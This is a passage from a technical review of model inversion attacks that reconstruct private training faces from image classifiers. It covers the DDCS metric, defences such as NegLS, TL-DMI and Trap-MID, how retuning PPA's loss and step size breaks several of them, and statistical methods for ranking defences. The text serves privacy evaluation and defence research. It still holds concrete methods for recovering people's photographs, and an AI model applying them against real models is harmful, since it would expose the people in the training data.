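5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the smallest entry in each list in place of the average, which gives DDCS_best.

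A small example shows how DDCS differs from the other measures. Suppose one number describes each image, and the private images are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Attack A outputs 0.1 five times. Attack B outputs 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The last column is for B's output with four more copies of 0.5.

| Measure | A | B | B with four extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to nearest private image (lower is closer) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
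| Fréchet distance (lower is closer) | 23.2 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Precision, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Density, k = 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.89 |
| Coverage by neighbourhood, k = 1 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Coverage by nearest match | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| DDCS, c = 1 (both versions) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A scores better on mean distance, although it reproduces only one private image almost exactly and misses the other four. It also scores better on density, because it repeats the point 0.1, which lies in two private neighbourhoods. B scores better on recall, DDCS and both kinds of coverage. A's DDCS is one fifth of 1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.18. B's is 0.67, because all five images contribute 1/(0.5 + 1).

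The four extra copies don't change what B's output reveals, but they lower its mean from 4.5 to 2.7 and make the Fréchet distance more than six times as large. Recall falls too, because the copies at 0.5 now have neighbourhoods of radius zero. Coverage and DDCS do not change. Li and colleagues show the same effect with images. Two sets of reconstructions recovered the same four private images, but the set with duplicates had an FID of 27.5, compared with 18.3 for the other.

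The ranking of A and B in the table depends on the match threshold and the constant c. If a match had to be within 0.3, A would keep its coverage of 1/5 and B's would drop to zero. With c = 0, both attacks score 2. If A's image were at a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.1, A would win by 4 to 2 with c = 0 but lose by 0.19 to 0.67 with c = 1. With a small c, a few very close matches can dominate the score, while a large c makes DDCS almost proportional to coverage. The right choice depends on whether one near-perfect copy is worse than several rough ones, which the evaluator has to judge.

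Li and colleagues set c to 1 in tests that used copies of private images as the reconstructions, but they do not state the value of c for their attack results. It was probably smaller than 1. With c = 1, each private image contributes at most 1, so DDCS cannot exceed the share of private images that have a match. Li and colleagues describe most private images of the VGG16 face model as unmatched, which would keep DDCS below 0.5, yet PPA has a DDCS_best of 0.524 on that model.

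The choice of distance d affects both which images match and the scale of the scores. Li and colleagues use LPIPS, so matched images tend to have a similar pose and layout. For the same attacks, distances in the evaluation classifier's features were in the thousands, which would have made every DDCS value close to zero. Evaluators should therefore report d and c with any DDCS score, and compare scores only when both are the same.

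The main experiment used face models trained on about 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people from the UMDFaces dataset. It compared PPA with two variants that start from a modified generator. HLoss uses an idea from KEDMI and trains the generator to produce images that the target model classifies confidently. The new attack also trains the generator this way, but adds a constraint that keeps the images realistic and combines the results with those from an ordinary generator. The coverage column uses Naeem's definition.

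| Attack on VGG16 | Attack accuracy | FID | Coverage | DDCS_avg | DDCS_best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLoss | 49.6% | 64.0 | 0.160 | 0.416 | 0.431 |
| PPA | 97.7% | 48.4 | 0.321 | 0.505 | 0.524 |
| New attack | 97.7% | 47.6 | 0.391 | 0.677 | 0.711 |

The new attack and PPA have the same attack accuracy and nearly the same FID, but the new attack's DDCS_avg is 34% higher. Li and colleagues report that its matches were about as close as PPA's and that the gain came from matching more private images. Two generators plausibly produce more kinds of image than one. However, they also found that DDCS rises with the number of reconstructions, so the comparison is fair only if the combined set was no larger than PPA's, and they do not say whether it was.

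DDCS does not test whether a reconstruction shows the right person, so an inaccurate attack can still score well. HLoss has about half the attack accuracy of PPA, but its DDCS is only 18% lower. As written, the algorithm also searches the private images of all classes, so a failed reconstruction of one person can count as a match for a photograph of someone else. Restricting the search to the target class, as *SoK* does, would prevent these matches. To add a test of identity, the evaluator could first drop the reconstructions that a human or multimodal judge rejects, then run the algorithm on the rest.

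### Private images without a match

Strong attacks leave many private images without a match. Li and colleagues measured PPA's coverage at between 0.30 and 0.32 on four face models, so about 70% of the private photographs had no reconstruction in their neighbourhood. The new attack still missed at least 60%. On models trained to recognise dog breeds, PPA missed about 95%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of poses, positions and settings in the dog photographs, whereas the face photographs are aligned and cropped. Among the faces too, the unmatched photographs usually had more complex features than the matched ones.

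These shares make it unlikely that the attacks recover whole training sets, but they do not measure how many photographs are safe. Even a perfect set of new photographs would leave some private images unmatched, and the number would grow if the attack output few images. Under the nearest-match rule, a photograph can also go unmatched because a near-duplicate is slightly closer to the attack's output. If a photographer took two almost identical pictures and the attack recovered one, the other would count as unmatched although its content was exposed.

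Li and colleagues suggest that data owners use DDCS to find the photographs most at risk, then alter them or leave them out of training. For dogs, the matched pairs often shared the animal's posture and the general scene. This could be leakage about the individual photograph or chance, because the nearest of thousands of photographs will usually have a similar pose. Running the same matching on held-out photographs, as in the test for memorised photographs, would help distinguish leakage from chance.

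## Attacking defended models hard enough

The measures described so far score the images an attack produces. If those images get worse after a developer adds a defence, the model may reveal less about the people in its training data, or the attack, with the settings used, may have missed what the model still reveals. An attack's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on leakage, even when the measure of success makes no mistakes.

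Researchers usually test a defence by running PPA or another attack with its published settings. Most of the defences below are newer than PPA, and several work by disrupting the kind of search PPA performs. A low attack score against such a defence may mean that the search failed rather than that the model is private.

### What the defences change

All the main defences change how the developer trains the model.

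| Defence | Change to training | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| MID | Penalises the mutual information between images and what the model computes from them | The outputs carry less information about the inputs |
| BiDO | Penalises dependence between images and internal features, and rewards dependence between those features and the outputs | The same, with less loss of accuracy |
| TL-DMI | Starts from a model trained on public images, and trains only the later layers on private ones | Fewer parameters hold private information |
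| MIDRE | Blanks out random parts of the training images | The model rarely sees a whole face |
| NegLS | Uses negative label smoothing | The scores give the attacker little guidance |
| RoLSS | Removes a skip connection in the last stage of the network | The attacker gets less useful gradients |
| Trap-MID | Plants a trigger pattern for each label | The search finds the trigger instead of the face |

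A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives gradients a more direct path back to the image. One variant of RoLSS, RoLSS-SSF, weakens the connection instead of removing it, and the other, TTS, trains the network in two stages. Liu and Chen introduced the trigger patterns, or trapdoors, in *Trap-MID* (2024). An image that contains the trigger gets the corresponding label whatever else it shows, so the trigger is a shortcut to a high score.

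In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp and colleagues class MID, BiDO and TL-DMI as attempts to remove private information, and NegLS, RoLSS and Trap-MID as attempts to obstruct the attack's gradients. MIDRE's stated aim puts it in the first group. But a defence may not work as its designers intended. Torp and colleagues measured HSIC, the statistical dependence that BiDO penalises, at four depths of a ResNet-152. It was about 74 at every depth with BiDO, and 72 to 73 without any defence. When they changed BiDO's weights so that HSIC fell below 10 at the first three depths, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. The changed model was also a little more accurate, which may explain the rise, but the large drop in HSIC gave no visible protection.

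NegLS is the clearest case of a defence that disturbs the search. With C classes, label smoothing replaces the label vector y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, with

(1 − α) · y + α/C

With three classes and α = −0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). Training can then always lower the loss by pushing the other classes' scores closer to zero, so the model becomes extremely confident almost everywhere. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* illustrates the effect with points on a plane. The attack started from a point in one class and moved until the model gave another class a score above 95%. It needed 763 steps against an ordinary model but only 53 against a NegLS model, where it stopped just past the class boundary, far from any training point.

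The same paper measures the effect at separate stages of PPA on FaceScrub. From identical starting vectors, the search reached an attack accuracy of 83% when an ordinary model guided it and 17% when a NegLS model did. When the NegLS model chose the starting vectors and the ordinary model guided the search, attack accuracy was 70%. Most of the protection therefore arises during the search. On the NegLS model, the gradient kept changing direction, and later steps often went at right angles to the previous one or even backwards.

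### The same mistake with adversarial examples

Defences against adversarial examples had this problem first. Smith and colleagues recall that these defences repeatedly looked robust because the attacks used to test them could not optimise properly. For example, if a model rounds every pixel to one of a few values before it classifies an image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. The attacker can get round this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such effects "obfuscated gradients" and warned that they give a false sense of security. Researchers responded by adapting their attacks to each defence.

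*Be Careful What You Smooth For* makes this error when it concludes that negative smoothing (NegLS) also makes models more robust to adversarial examples. On FaceScrub, a standard multi-step attack that tried to cause any wrong label succeeded on 100% of images against an ordinary model but on only 14% against the NegLS model. The same kind of attack succeeded 98.5% of the time against the NegLS model when it aimed for one particular wrong label. Each of those successes also counts as causing a wrong label, so the 14% must be due to a failure of the first attack's search. Smith and colleagues later ran a stronger set of attacks on a NegLS model of the same design, with the same limit on pixel changes, and its accuracy fell to zero.

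### Changing only the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues applied the lesson to model inversion. They compared 13 versions of a model: one undefended, nine with defences, two with adversarial training, and one with MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. They trained or obtained each version for two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA) and two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169). They then attacked each resulting model with standard PPA and two modified forms of it, for a total of 156 combinations. The generator and the target models stayed the same.

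Both modified attacks start with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005. Both also replace PPA's hyperbolic loss. The first uses ordinary cross-entropy, which is the identity loss −log P_T. The second borrows negative smoothing from the defence and uses

L = −Σ_j q_j log p_j, with q = (1 − α) · y + α/C and α = −0.05

where y is now the label vector of the person under attack and p_j is the target model's score for class j. The gradient of L with respect to the target logit is p_y − q_y, and with 530 classes q_y is about 1.05. At a target score of 0.99, the gradient is −0.06, six times as large as with cross-entropy. As the score approaches 1, it approaches −0.05 instead of vanishing, so the search still gets a signal from an overconfident model.

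The table gives results for ResNet-152, with standard PPA first in each cell and the best of the three attacks second. AT-AT trains a model to be easy to fool with adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues built it to test a theory about privacy, and Smith and colleagues do not consider it practical.

| Target model | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | FaceScrub: FaceNet distance | CelebA: attack accuracy | CelebA: FaceNet distance |
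|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.823 → 0.969 | 0.806 → 0.712 | 0.459 → 0.695 | 0.852 → 0.838 |
| MID | 0.391 → 0.590 | 0.950 → 0.867 | 0.474 → 0.781 | 0.821 → 0.709 |
| BiDO | 0.754 → 0.876 | 0.832 → 0.797 | 0.362 → 0.521 | 0.923 → 0.876 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 → 0.459 | 1.088 → 0.954 | 0.281 → 0.513 | 0.929 → 0.863 |
| MIDRE | 0.456 → 0.704 | 0.891 → 0.815 | 0.167 → 0.258 | 0.987 → 0.951 |
| NegLS | 0.105 → 0.692 | 1.217 → 0.796 | 0.340 → 0.359 | 0.908 → 0.897 |
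| RoLSS | 0.474 → 0.631 | 0.858 → 0.832 | 0.046 → 0.072 | 1.147 → 1.117 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 → 0.873 | 0.980 → 0.777 | 0.092 → 0.302 | 1.358 → 1.150 |
| AT-AT | 0.058 → 0.058 | 1.225 → 1.225 | 0.049 → 0.055 | 1.245 → 1.245 |

On FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose more than sixfold against NegLS and more than doubled against Trap-MID, although neither modified attack uses knowledge of Trap-MID's trapdoors. It also tripled against TL-DMI, which isn't designed to obstruct gradients. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a defence's stated mechanism whether the attack needs tuning.

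Tuning the attack also raised its accuracy against the undefended model, so the fair comparison is between tuned results. The tuned attack's accuracy against Trap-MID is 0.873, which is higher than standard PPA's accuracy against the undefended model (0.823) but lower than the tuned attack's (0.969). On CelebA, tuning even makes NegLS look better, because attack accuracy against it barely changed while accuracy against the undefended model rose by 24 points, widening the gap from 12 points to 34.

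The small rise for NegLS on CelebA could be due to chance, since each attack targeted only 100 people. In the same setting, the modified attack with cross-entropy scored 0.250, which was worse than standard PPA. On DenseNet-169, the attack with negative smoothing raised the score against NegLS from 0.208 to 0.839 on FaceScrub but only from 0.528 to 0.611 on CelebA. NegLS may obstruct the search less on CelebA, or the attack may need some other change.

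The modifications do not carry over well to IF-GMI, where they helped against only three of the 13 ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub. The score against NegLS rose from 0.087 to 0.532, but the score against the undefended model fell from 0.976 to 0.908 with one modification and to 0.781 with the other. Against MIDRE, standard IF-GMI (0.774) beat all three forms of PPA. No single attack or setting was strongest against every model.

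Some designers of defences had already tried to adapt attacks. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* reports testing six changes to PPA against NegLS, one at a time. Making the step size ten times as large raised attack accuracy from 14% to 19%, and using cross-entropy loss raised it to 24%, the best result. Smith and colleagues combined those two changes and reached 47% on their own NegLS model, where standard PPA reached 11%. The two experiments may differ in their models and in when the step size was reduced, but testing changes one at a time can miss a combination that works.

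For Trap-MID, Liu and Chen modified PLG-MI to steer its images away from the trapdoor patterns and towards ordinary public faces. Smith and colleagues report that MIDRE was tested against an attacker who knew which parts of the images training had erased, and that this knowledge did not help. Attacks aimed at a defence's mechanism are worth running, but the results for Trap-MID show that an evaluator should also try ordinary changes to the optimisation.

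### Whether the extra successes show the right person

Smith and colleagues measured these gains with evaluation classifiers, so some of the extra successes could be false positives. The attack did not use FaceNet, and the FaceNet distances suggest that the largest gains are at least partly real. For NegLS on FaceScrub, the distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly below the undefended model's distance under standard PPA. The robust evaluator's score for NegLS also rose, from 0.069 to 0.476.

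Other gains are more doubtful. For the undefended CelebA model, attack accuracy rose by 24 points, but the distance to the private images fell by only 0.014. For the FaceScrub model with weaker adversarial training, the attack with negative smoothing raised attack accuracy from 0.676 to 0.842, but its images were slightly further from the private ones (0.766 against 0.758). A loss that keeps changing the image when the target score is already near 1 may add patterns that classifiers respond to but people cannot see.

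Attack accuracy alone can hide the effect of a defence. In the NegLS paper, the PLG-MI attack on small CelebA images reached 72% accuracy against a NegLS model and 71% against an undefended one. But against the NegLS model, FID rose from 22 to 79, and the images were poor and nearly identical. The paper describes the attack as having, in some sense, collapsed into an adversarial example.

Ho and colleagues used their multimodal judge to score reconstructions from four defended models, but they ran PPA with its published settings. From their figures, the judge confirmed about 20% of the counted successes for a NegLS ResNet-101, and 30% for the undefended version. If the 20% also held for the tuned attack of Smith and colleagues, an attack accuracy of 69% would mean that about 14% of all images were confirmed successes, up from 2%. Confirmed successes would rise by the same factor as attack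 accuracy, but the level of leakage would be far lower. But the share could easily change with the attack. The raters in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* also saw images from an attack with fixed settings, so neither test measures how many of the extra successes people would recognise.

### Signs that the search failed

Several checks can reveal a failed search without any new measure of likeness.

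- An attacker with less access does better. On small CelebA images, NegLS cut the attack accuracy of KEDMI, which uses gradients, from 44% to 24%, and that of RLB-MI, which uses only scores, from 52% to 19%. BREP-MI, which sees only labels, got 49% with or without the defence. The information was still in the model, and the scores and gradients had merely become harder to use.
- More effort keeps helping. If doubling the number of steps or starting vectors still raises the success rate, the search has not finished.
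- The target score reaches its maximum within a few steps, or successive gradients point in unrelated directions. A steadily rising score does not rule out failure, because the score can rise without any gain in likeness.
- A better answer exists that the search missed. The evaluator can use a private photograph to find a generator image that resembles the target, then compute the attack's loss for it. If that loss is lower than the attack's final loss, the search failed. This is only a diagnosis, and the image must not count as a reconstruction.

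The gradients themselves are harder to interpret. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* proposes an alignment score, ‖P∇L‖ / ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and P projects it onto the directions in which the generator can change the image. The score is 1 if the whole gradient lies in those directions. For a random direction it is about √(k/d), where k is the number of generator inputs and d is the number of pixel values.

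Under standard PPA on FaceScrub, Smith and colleagues measured gradient scores of 0.216 for NegLS and 0.144 for the undefended model. Pictures of the NegLS gradients also showed eyes, a nose and a mouth. Since the gradients were useful but attack accuracy was only 0.105, there is good reason to suspect the search. Trap-MID scored only 0.011, and its gradients looked much less like a face. Its attack accuracy later rose to 0.873, so poor gradients along one search path do not show that an attack would fail along every path.

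### A tuning procedure

The following procedure gives each defence a fair test.

1. Reproduce a published result on an undefended model. Standard PPA reached 82% on FaceScrub and 46% on CelebA in the experiments of Smith and colleagues, against 94% and 82% for the same architecture in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*. Different models, crops or evaluators may explain this, but part of the gain from tuning could also come from a weak starting point.
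2. Fix the strength of each defence and report the model's ordinary accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that standard PPA still reached 95% to 97% against NegLS, but they used smoothing factors of −0.005 and −0.01, much weaker than the usual −0.05, on an unusually accurate model.
3. List the settings to try before running any attack. The list should cover several losses, step sizes and numbers of starting vectors, in combination. It should also include a second gradient attack, a label-only attack, and one attack aimed at the defence's mechanism. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, as the alignment paper proposes, is another option.
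4. Give every model the same budget, including the undefended one. PPA with 200 candidates and 50 steps needs 10,000 gradient computations per person. Trying 12 settings on 20 people takes 2.4 million, compared with 1 million for a final run on 100 people. If one defence needs a costly special attack, the others should get the same amount of extra computation.
5. Choose one setting per model on the tuning group, then run it on different people. Picking the best setting separately for each person would use private information to select outputs. A real attacker could choose a setting without private photographs by training a model with the same defence on public faces and practising on that.
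6. Report the strongest attack, with its distances and the share of successes that people or a multimodal judge confirm, and list the other runs. All the figures should come from the same run. Smith and colleagues chose the best accuracy and the best distance separately, so for RoLSS on CelebA the two numbers come from different attacks.
7. Repeat the checks for a failed search on the final attack. If any of them still points to failure, the result is inconclusive, however low the success rate.

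## Ranking defences on several measures

Even after a developer has attacked several defended models hard enough, which defence ranks best can depend on how the images are scored. Ho and colleagues ran PPA, with its published settings, against five versions of a ResNet-101 trained on FaceScrub, and scored the reconstructions with both an evaluation classifier and their multimodal judge. The table shows reductions relative to the undefended model.

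| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Reduction | Accepted by judge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.86% | 84.69% | – | 28.68% | – |
| RoLSS | 92.98% | 43.47% | 49% | 19.46% | 32% |
| TTS | 94.16% | 42.52% | 50% | 18.44% | 36% |
| TL-DMI | 92.51% | 34.17% | 60% | 25.09% | 13% |
| NegLS | 92.21% | 16.56% | 80% | 10.54% | 63% |

TL-DMI protects better than RoLSS and TTS when measured by attack accuracy, but worse than either, and hardly better than no defence, when measured by the judge's verdicts. NegLS ranks first on both measures, but its lead is the least secure result in the table because tuning the attack helps so much against NegLS.

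### Where the reversal comes from

Ho and colleagues think misleading patterns transfer less well from these defended models to the evaluation classifier. The frozen layers of TL-DMI and the altered labels of NegLS make the target model less similar to that classifier. RoLSS and TTS remove some skip connections, which are known to help adversarial examples transfer. If they are right, attack accuracy would fall partly because the evaluation classifier accepts fewer wrong faces, which does not improve privacy.

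The published error rates allow a check. They imply the following split of all the reconstructions from each model.

| Target model | Both accept | Only the classifier accepts | Only the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 25.7% | 59.0% | 3.0% |
| RoLSS | 10.7% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| TTS | 10.4% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| TL-DMI | 10.8% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| NegLS | 3.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

With TL-DMI, attack accuracy falls by 50.5 points, and 35.6 of those points are images that the judge rejects anyway, which fits the explanation. But the share of images that both the classifier and the judge accept is practically the same for RoLSS, TTS and TL-DMI. TL-DMI does worse with the judge only because the judge accepts another 14% of its images, which the classifier rejects. The judge makes mistakes too, so people would have to look at a sample of those images to settle which defence leaks less.

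If the judge's wrong acceptances are equally common for every model, they cannot change the order of the defences, but they make every reduction look smaller. For example, if the judge accepted 95% of true matches and 10% of non-matches for every model, the corrected reduction would be 19% for TL-DMI and 49% for RoLSS.

Other evidence favours TL-DMI. Smith and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 models trained with each defence, which had nearly equal test accuracy (89.1% and 88.6%). Under standard PPA, the reconstructions from the TL-DMI model were much further from the private photographs in FaceNet's feature space (1.088 against 0.858 for RoLSS). The robust evaluator assigned 13% of them to the right person, against 47% for RoLSS. FaceNet was not trained on the private labels, so weak transfer to an evaluation classifier cannot explain the larger FaceNet distance. The networks and perhaps the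 strength of the defences differ between the two studies, but the judge's ranking is clearly not conclusive.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

A defence can also lower every leakage score by making the model less accurate. On CelebA, the RoLSS version of ResNet-152, which removes a skip connection, recognises 54% of test photographs correctly, compared with 85% for the undefended model. The 5% attack accuracy against it is therefore weak evidence that removing a skip connection is a useful defence.

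It is fairer to compare a defended model with an undefended one of the same test accuracy, such as the early-stopped ResNet-152 in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Stopping early lowered attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 88% to 63%, while a TL-DMI model of about the same test accuracy had 16%. Lower test accuracy alone would therefore explain about 25 of the 72 points by which TL-DMI appears to reduce attack accuracy. The other 47 points separate two models of nearly equal test accuracy. FaceNet distance was also larger for TL-DMI (1.072 against 0.852), which indicates a less successful attack.

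One early-stopped model gives only one point of comparison, so it is better to stop training at several points, plot leakage against test accuracy, and compare each defence with the curve at the same test accuracy. The developer should also test each defence at several strengths. On CelebA, TL-DMI with six frozen layers has a test accuracy of 69% and an attack accuracy of 8%. With five frozen layers, the figures are 81% and 28%. Someone who tested only one setting could conclude that TL-DMI is very private or that it is reasonably accurate, depending on the setting.

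Qiu and colleagues tested defences on an unusually accurate ResNet-152, with a test accuracy of 98.5%. PPA's attack accuracy was 97% without a defence and between 95% and 100% with MID, BiDO, NegLS or TL-DMI, each at two strengths. The strengths included the usual ones for MID and BiDO, but NegLS was weaker than usual. These scores are too close to 100% to separate the four defences. By FaceNet distance, reconstructions from the MID and TL-DMI models were mostly closer to the private photographs than those from the undefended model. TTS lowered attack accuracy to 86% and raised the FaceNet distance from 0.588 to 0.707, while test accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot reduce leakage without a loss of accuracy, and that all the training-time defences fail in this setting, but their own results for TTS are better than that.

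### Keeping the measures apart

If the measures are combined into one weighted score, the ranking of defences can depend on the weights. In the results from Ho and colleagues, the plain average of attack accuracy and the judge's acceptance rate is 29.6% for TL-DMI and 30.5% for TTS, so TL-DMI ranks higher, since lower is better. If attack accuracy gets a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the scores are 28.7% and 28.1%, and TTS ranks higher. The data give no reason to prefer either weight. Averages also count the same error twice when two of the measures share it, as attack accuracy and distance in the evaluation classifier's features do.

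A table with one column per measure avoids this. A developer can rule out a defence if another is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. On test accuracy, attack accuracy and the judge's rate, this rules out only RoLSS, because TTS is better on all three. The undefended model stays because it has the highest test accuracy, and TL-DMI stays because it has a lower attack accuracy than TTS and a slightly higher test accuracy than NegLS. If the developer decides not to count attack accuracy, TL-DMI is ruled out too, because TTS is better on the other two measures. The choice among the remaining models depends on how much test accuracy the developer will give up for privacy.

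The comparison should be repeated for each dataset. Smith and colleagues ran three PPA variants on ResNet-152. Against the strongest variant, MID does better than the undefended model on every measure for FaceScrub but worse on every measure for CelebA.

| | FaceScrub: undefended | FaceScrub: MID | CelebA: undefended | CelebA: MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 94.3% | 95.0% | 84.5% | 80.2% |
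| Attack accuracy | 96.9% | 59.0% | 69.5% | 78.1% |
| FaceNet distance | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.709 |

An average over the two datasets would make MID look moderately useful on both. The MID models came from Torp and colleagues, who used a lower learning rate on FaceScrub because it gave a stronger defence there. This may explain some of the difference between the datasets.

### Privacy and robustness to adversarial examples

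Resistance to adversarial examples should have its own column, because some defences seem to gain privacy by reducing that resistance. Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted a photograph only if the model withstood all four. At the usual ε of 0.031, robust accuracy was zero or nearly zero for every model, so they also tried much smaller values.

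| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, PPA | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 76.9% | 90.5% |

Among the undefended model, BiDO, MID and TL-DMI, models that leak less also have lower robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005. Torp and colleagues explain this through non-robust features, which are patterns that help a classifier but are invisible to people and destroyed by tiny changes. A model that relies on them can identify the person correctly while storing less of the visible face for an attacker to recover.

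They fitted a formula to 18 models, which were undefended or used one of these three defences:

log( μ / (1 − μ) ) = β_0 + β_1 · (test accuracy) + β_2 · R(0.0025) + β_3 · R(0.0005) + β_4 · R(0.00001)

Here μ is the expected attack accuracy and R(ε) is the robust accuracy at limit ε. The formula fitted very closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952. Test accuracy added almost nothing once robust accuracy was included. But five coefficients can fit 18 models from four training methods quite easily, so the formula should be judged by how well it works for other models.

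The formula did not predict leakage well for other defences. NegLS already breaks the pattern in the table, with little leakage but a robust accuracy close to MID's. When Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to 32 models with other defences or training methods, the pseudo-R² dropped to 0.317. Adversarially trained models and models with NegLS or MIDRE leaked much less than the formula predicted.

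Smith and colleagues suspected that weak attacks and the standard evaluator had hidden the relation. They refitted the formula to 16 models with the same three defences or none, then predicted leakage for the other 32. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-R² on the 32 other models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients, standard attack and evaluator | 0.317 | 34 points |
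| Refitted, standard attack and evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Refitted, strongest attack | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Refitted, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Refitted, strongest attack and robust evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

The relation partly recovers, but refitting produces the largest single gain in pseudo-R². The new fitting set, like the 32 test models, included DenseNet-169 models, whereas the original fitting set had ResNet-18 models instead. The robust evaluator may also be biased towards robust models, which would artificially strengthen the relation. An error of 16 points is too large for robust accuracy to replace running an attack.

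High robust accuracy combined with very low measured leakage can still be a warning that the attack may have failed. NegLS on FaceScrub showed this pattern, and a tuned attack later raised the attack accuracy against it more than sixfold.

The choice of adversarial attack also matters. Qiu and colleagues found that three standard attacks nearly always fooled an undefended model and most defended ones, so those attacks reveal little difference between the models. An attack that changes a single pixel succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended model, 87% against TL-DMI and 10% against TTS, so TTS looks like an exception to the trade-off on that attack. But when the PGD attack targeted one particular wrong label, TTS was the more vulnerable model (50% versus 17%).

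### Anti-adversarial training

A correlation across a few defences does not show that non-robust features cause the lower leakage. To test this, Torp and colleagues made a model rely on such features deliberately. Their method, anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), reverses ordinary adversarial training. For each training photograph x with label y, the developer picks a random other label y′ and finds a tiny change δ that makes the current model answer y′. The training loss is

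L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′)

so the model learns the right name for the clean photograph and the wrong name for the altered one. Since the two images look identical to a person, only invisible patterns can tell them apart.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub, adding the extra term to five chosen at random. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it, and the FaceNet distance rose by 0.43. This is strong evidence that AT-AT itself lowers measured leakage, but weaker evidence about why MID or TL-DMI works, because those methods also change other things.

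The main AT-AT model keeps a test accuracy of 93.9%, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.00001 is 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended model. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so an attacker who can only submit such files must change a pixel by at least 0.0039. A change of 0.00001 is about 400 times smaller and would be lost when the image was saved. The undefended model is also fragile before changes reach 0.0039, with a robust accuracy of 12% at ε = 0.0025. The practical loss of robustness may therefore be smaller than the gap between 96% and 12% suggests. It is still substantial against weaker attackers, since an attack at ε = 0.0025 that uses only the model's scores leaves the undefended model with 89% accuracy and the AT-AT model with 10%.

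The protection AT-AT gives also varies. The modified versions of PPA had almost no effect on it, but IF-GMI reached an attack accuracy of 39% against a DenseNet-169 trained with AT-AT on CelebA, compared with 82% for the undefended version. Training is unstable, with occasional sharp drops in accuracy, so Torp and colleagues saved the model whenever its validation accuracy reached a set range.

### How much of a difference is chance

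Papers often treat every reconstruction as a separate piece of evidence, but images of one person tend to succeed or fail together. Some faces are easy for the generator to produce and others are not. If the evaluator keeps m images per person and the outcomes for two images of the same person have correlation ρ, then n images carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. PPA on FaceScrub keeps 50 images for each of 530 people, or 26,500 in all. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 15.7, so the images are worth about 1,690 independent ones. For an attack accuracy of 88.2%, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Torp and colleagues used the smaller kind of margin, computed from 26,500 separate images. They attacked only 75 people on CelebA, where the same assumption gives a margin of about 6 points for a score near 50%, instead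 of 1.6.

Keeping more images of each person hardly helps. With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number is equivalent to only 3.3 independent images per person, so the evaluator should attack more people instead.

The evaluator does not have to assume a correlation. A bootstrap that resamples whole classes takes it into account:

1. Attack the same people in every model.
2. Draw as many people as there are in the experiment, at random and with replacement, and take all the images of each person drawn.
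3. Compute both defences' success rates on these people, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Testing every defence on the same people makes the comparison more precise, because a face that is easy to reconstruct from one model is often easy to reconstruct from another. Suppose success rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 35 points, and the evaluator tests each defence on 100 people. If each defence is tested on different people, the difference between two defences has a margin of error of about 10 points. If both are tested on the same people and the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.6, the margin is about 6 points. George and colleagues do something related in their audit of image embeddings, where the confidence intervals account for which images show the same person.

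The percentages from Ho and colleagues are consistent with 4,240 images per model, eight for each of 530 people. If ρ = 0.3, these carry about as much information as 1,370 independent images. In an unpaired comparison, the gap between TL-DMI and RoLSS in the judge's scores is 5.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.1, so the reversal is unlikely to come from the choice of people alone. TL-DMI's advantage over no defence is 3.6 points, with a margin of 3.3, and the gap between RoLSS and TTS is well within its margin.

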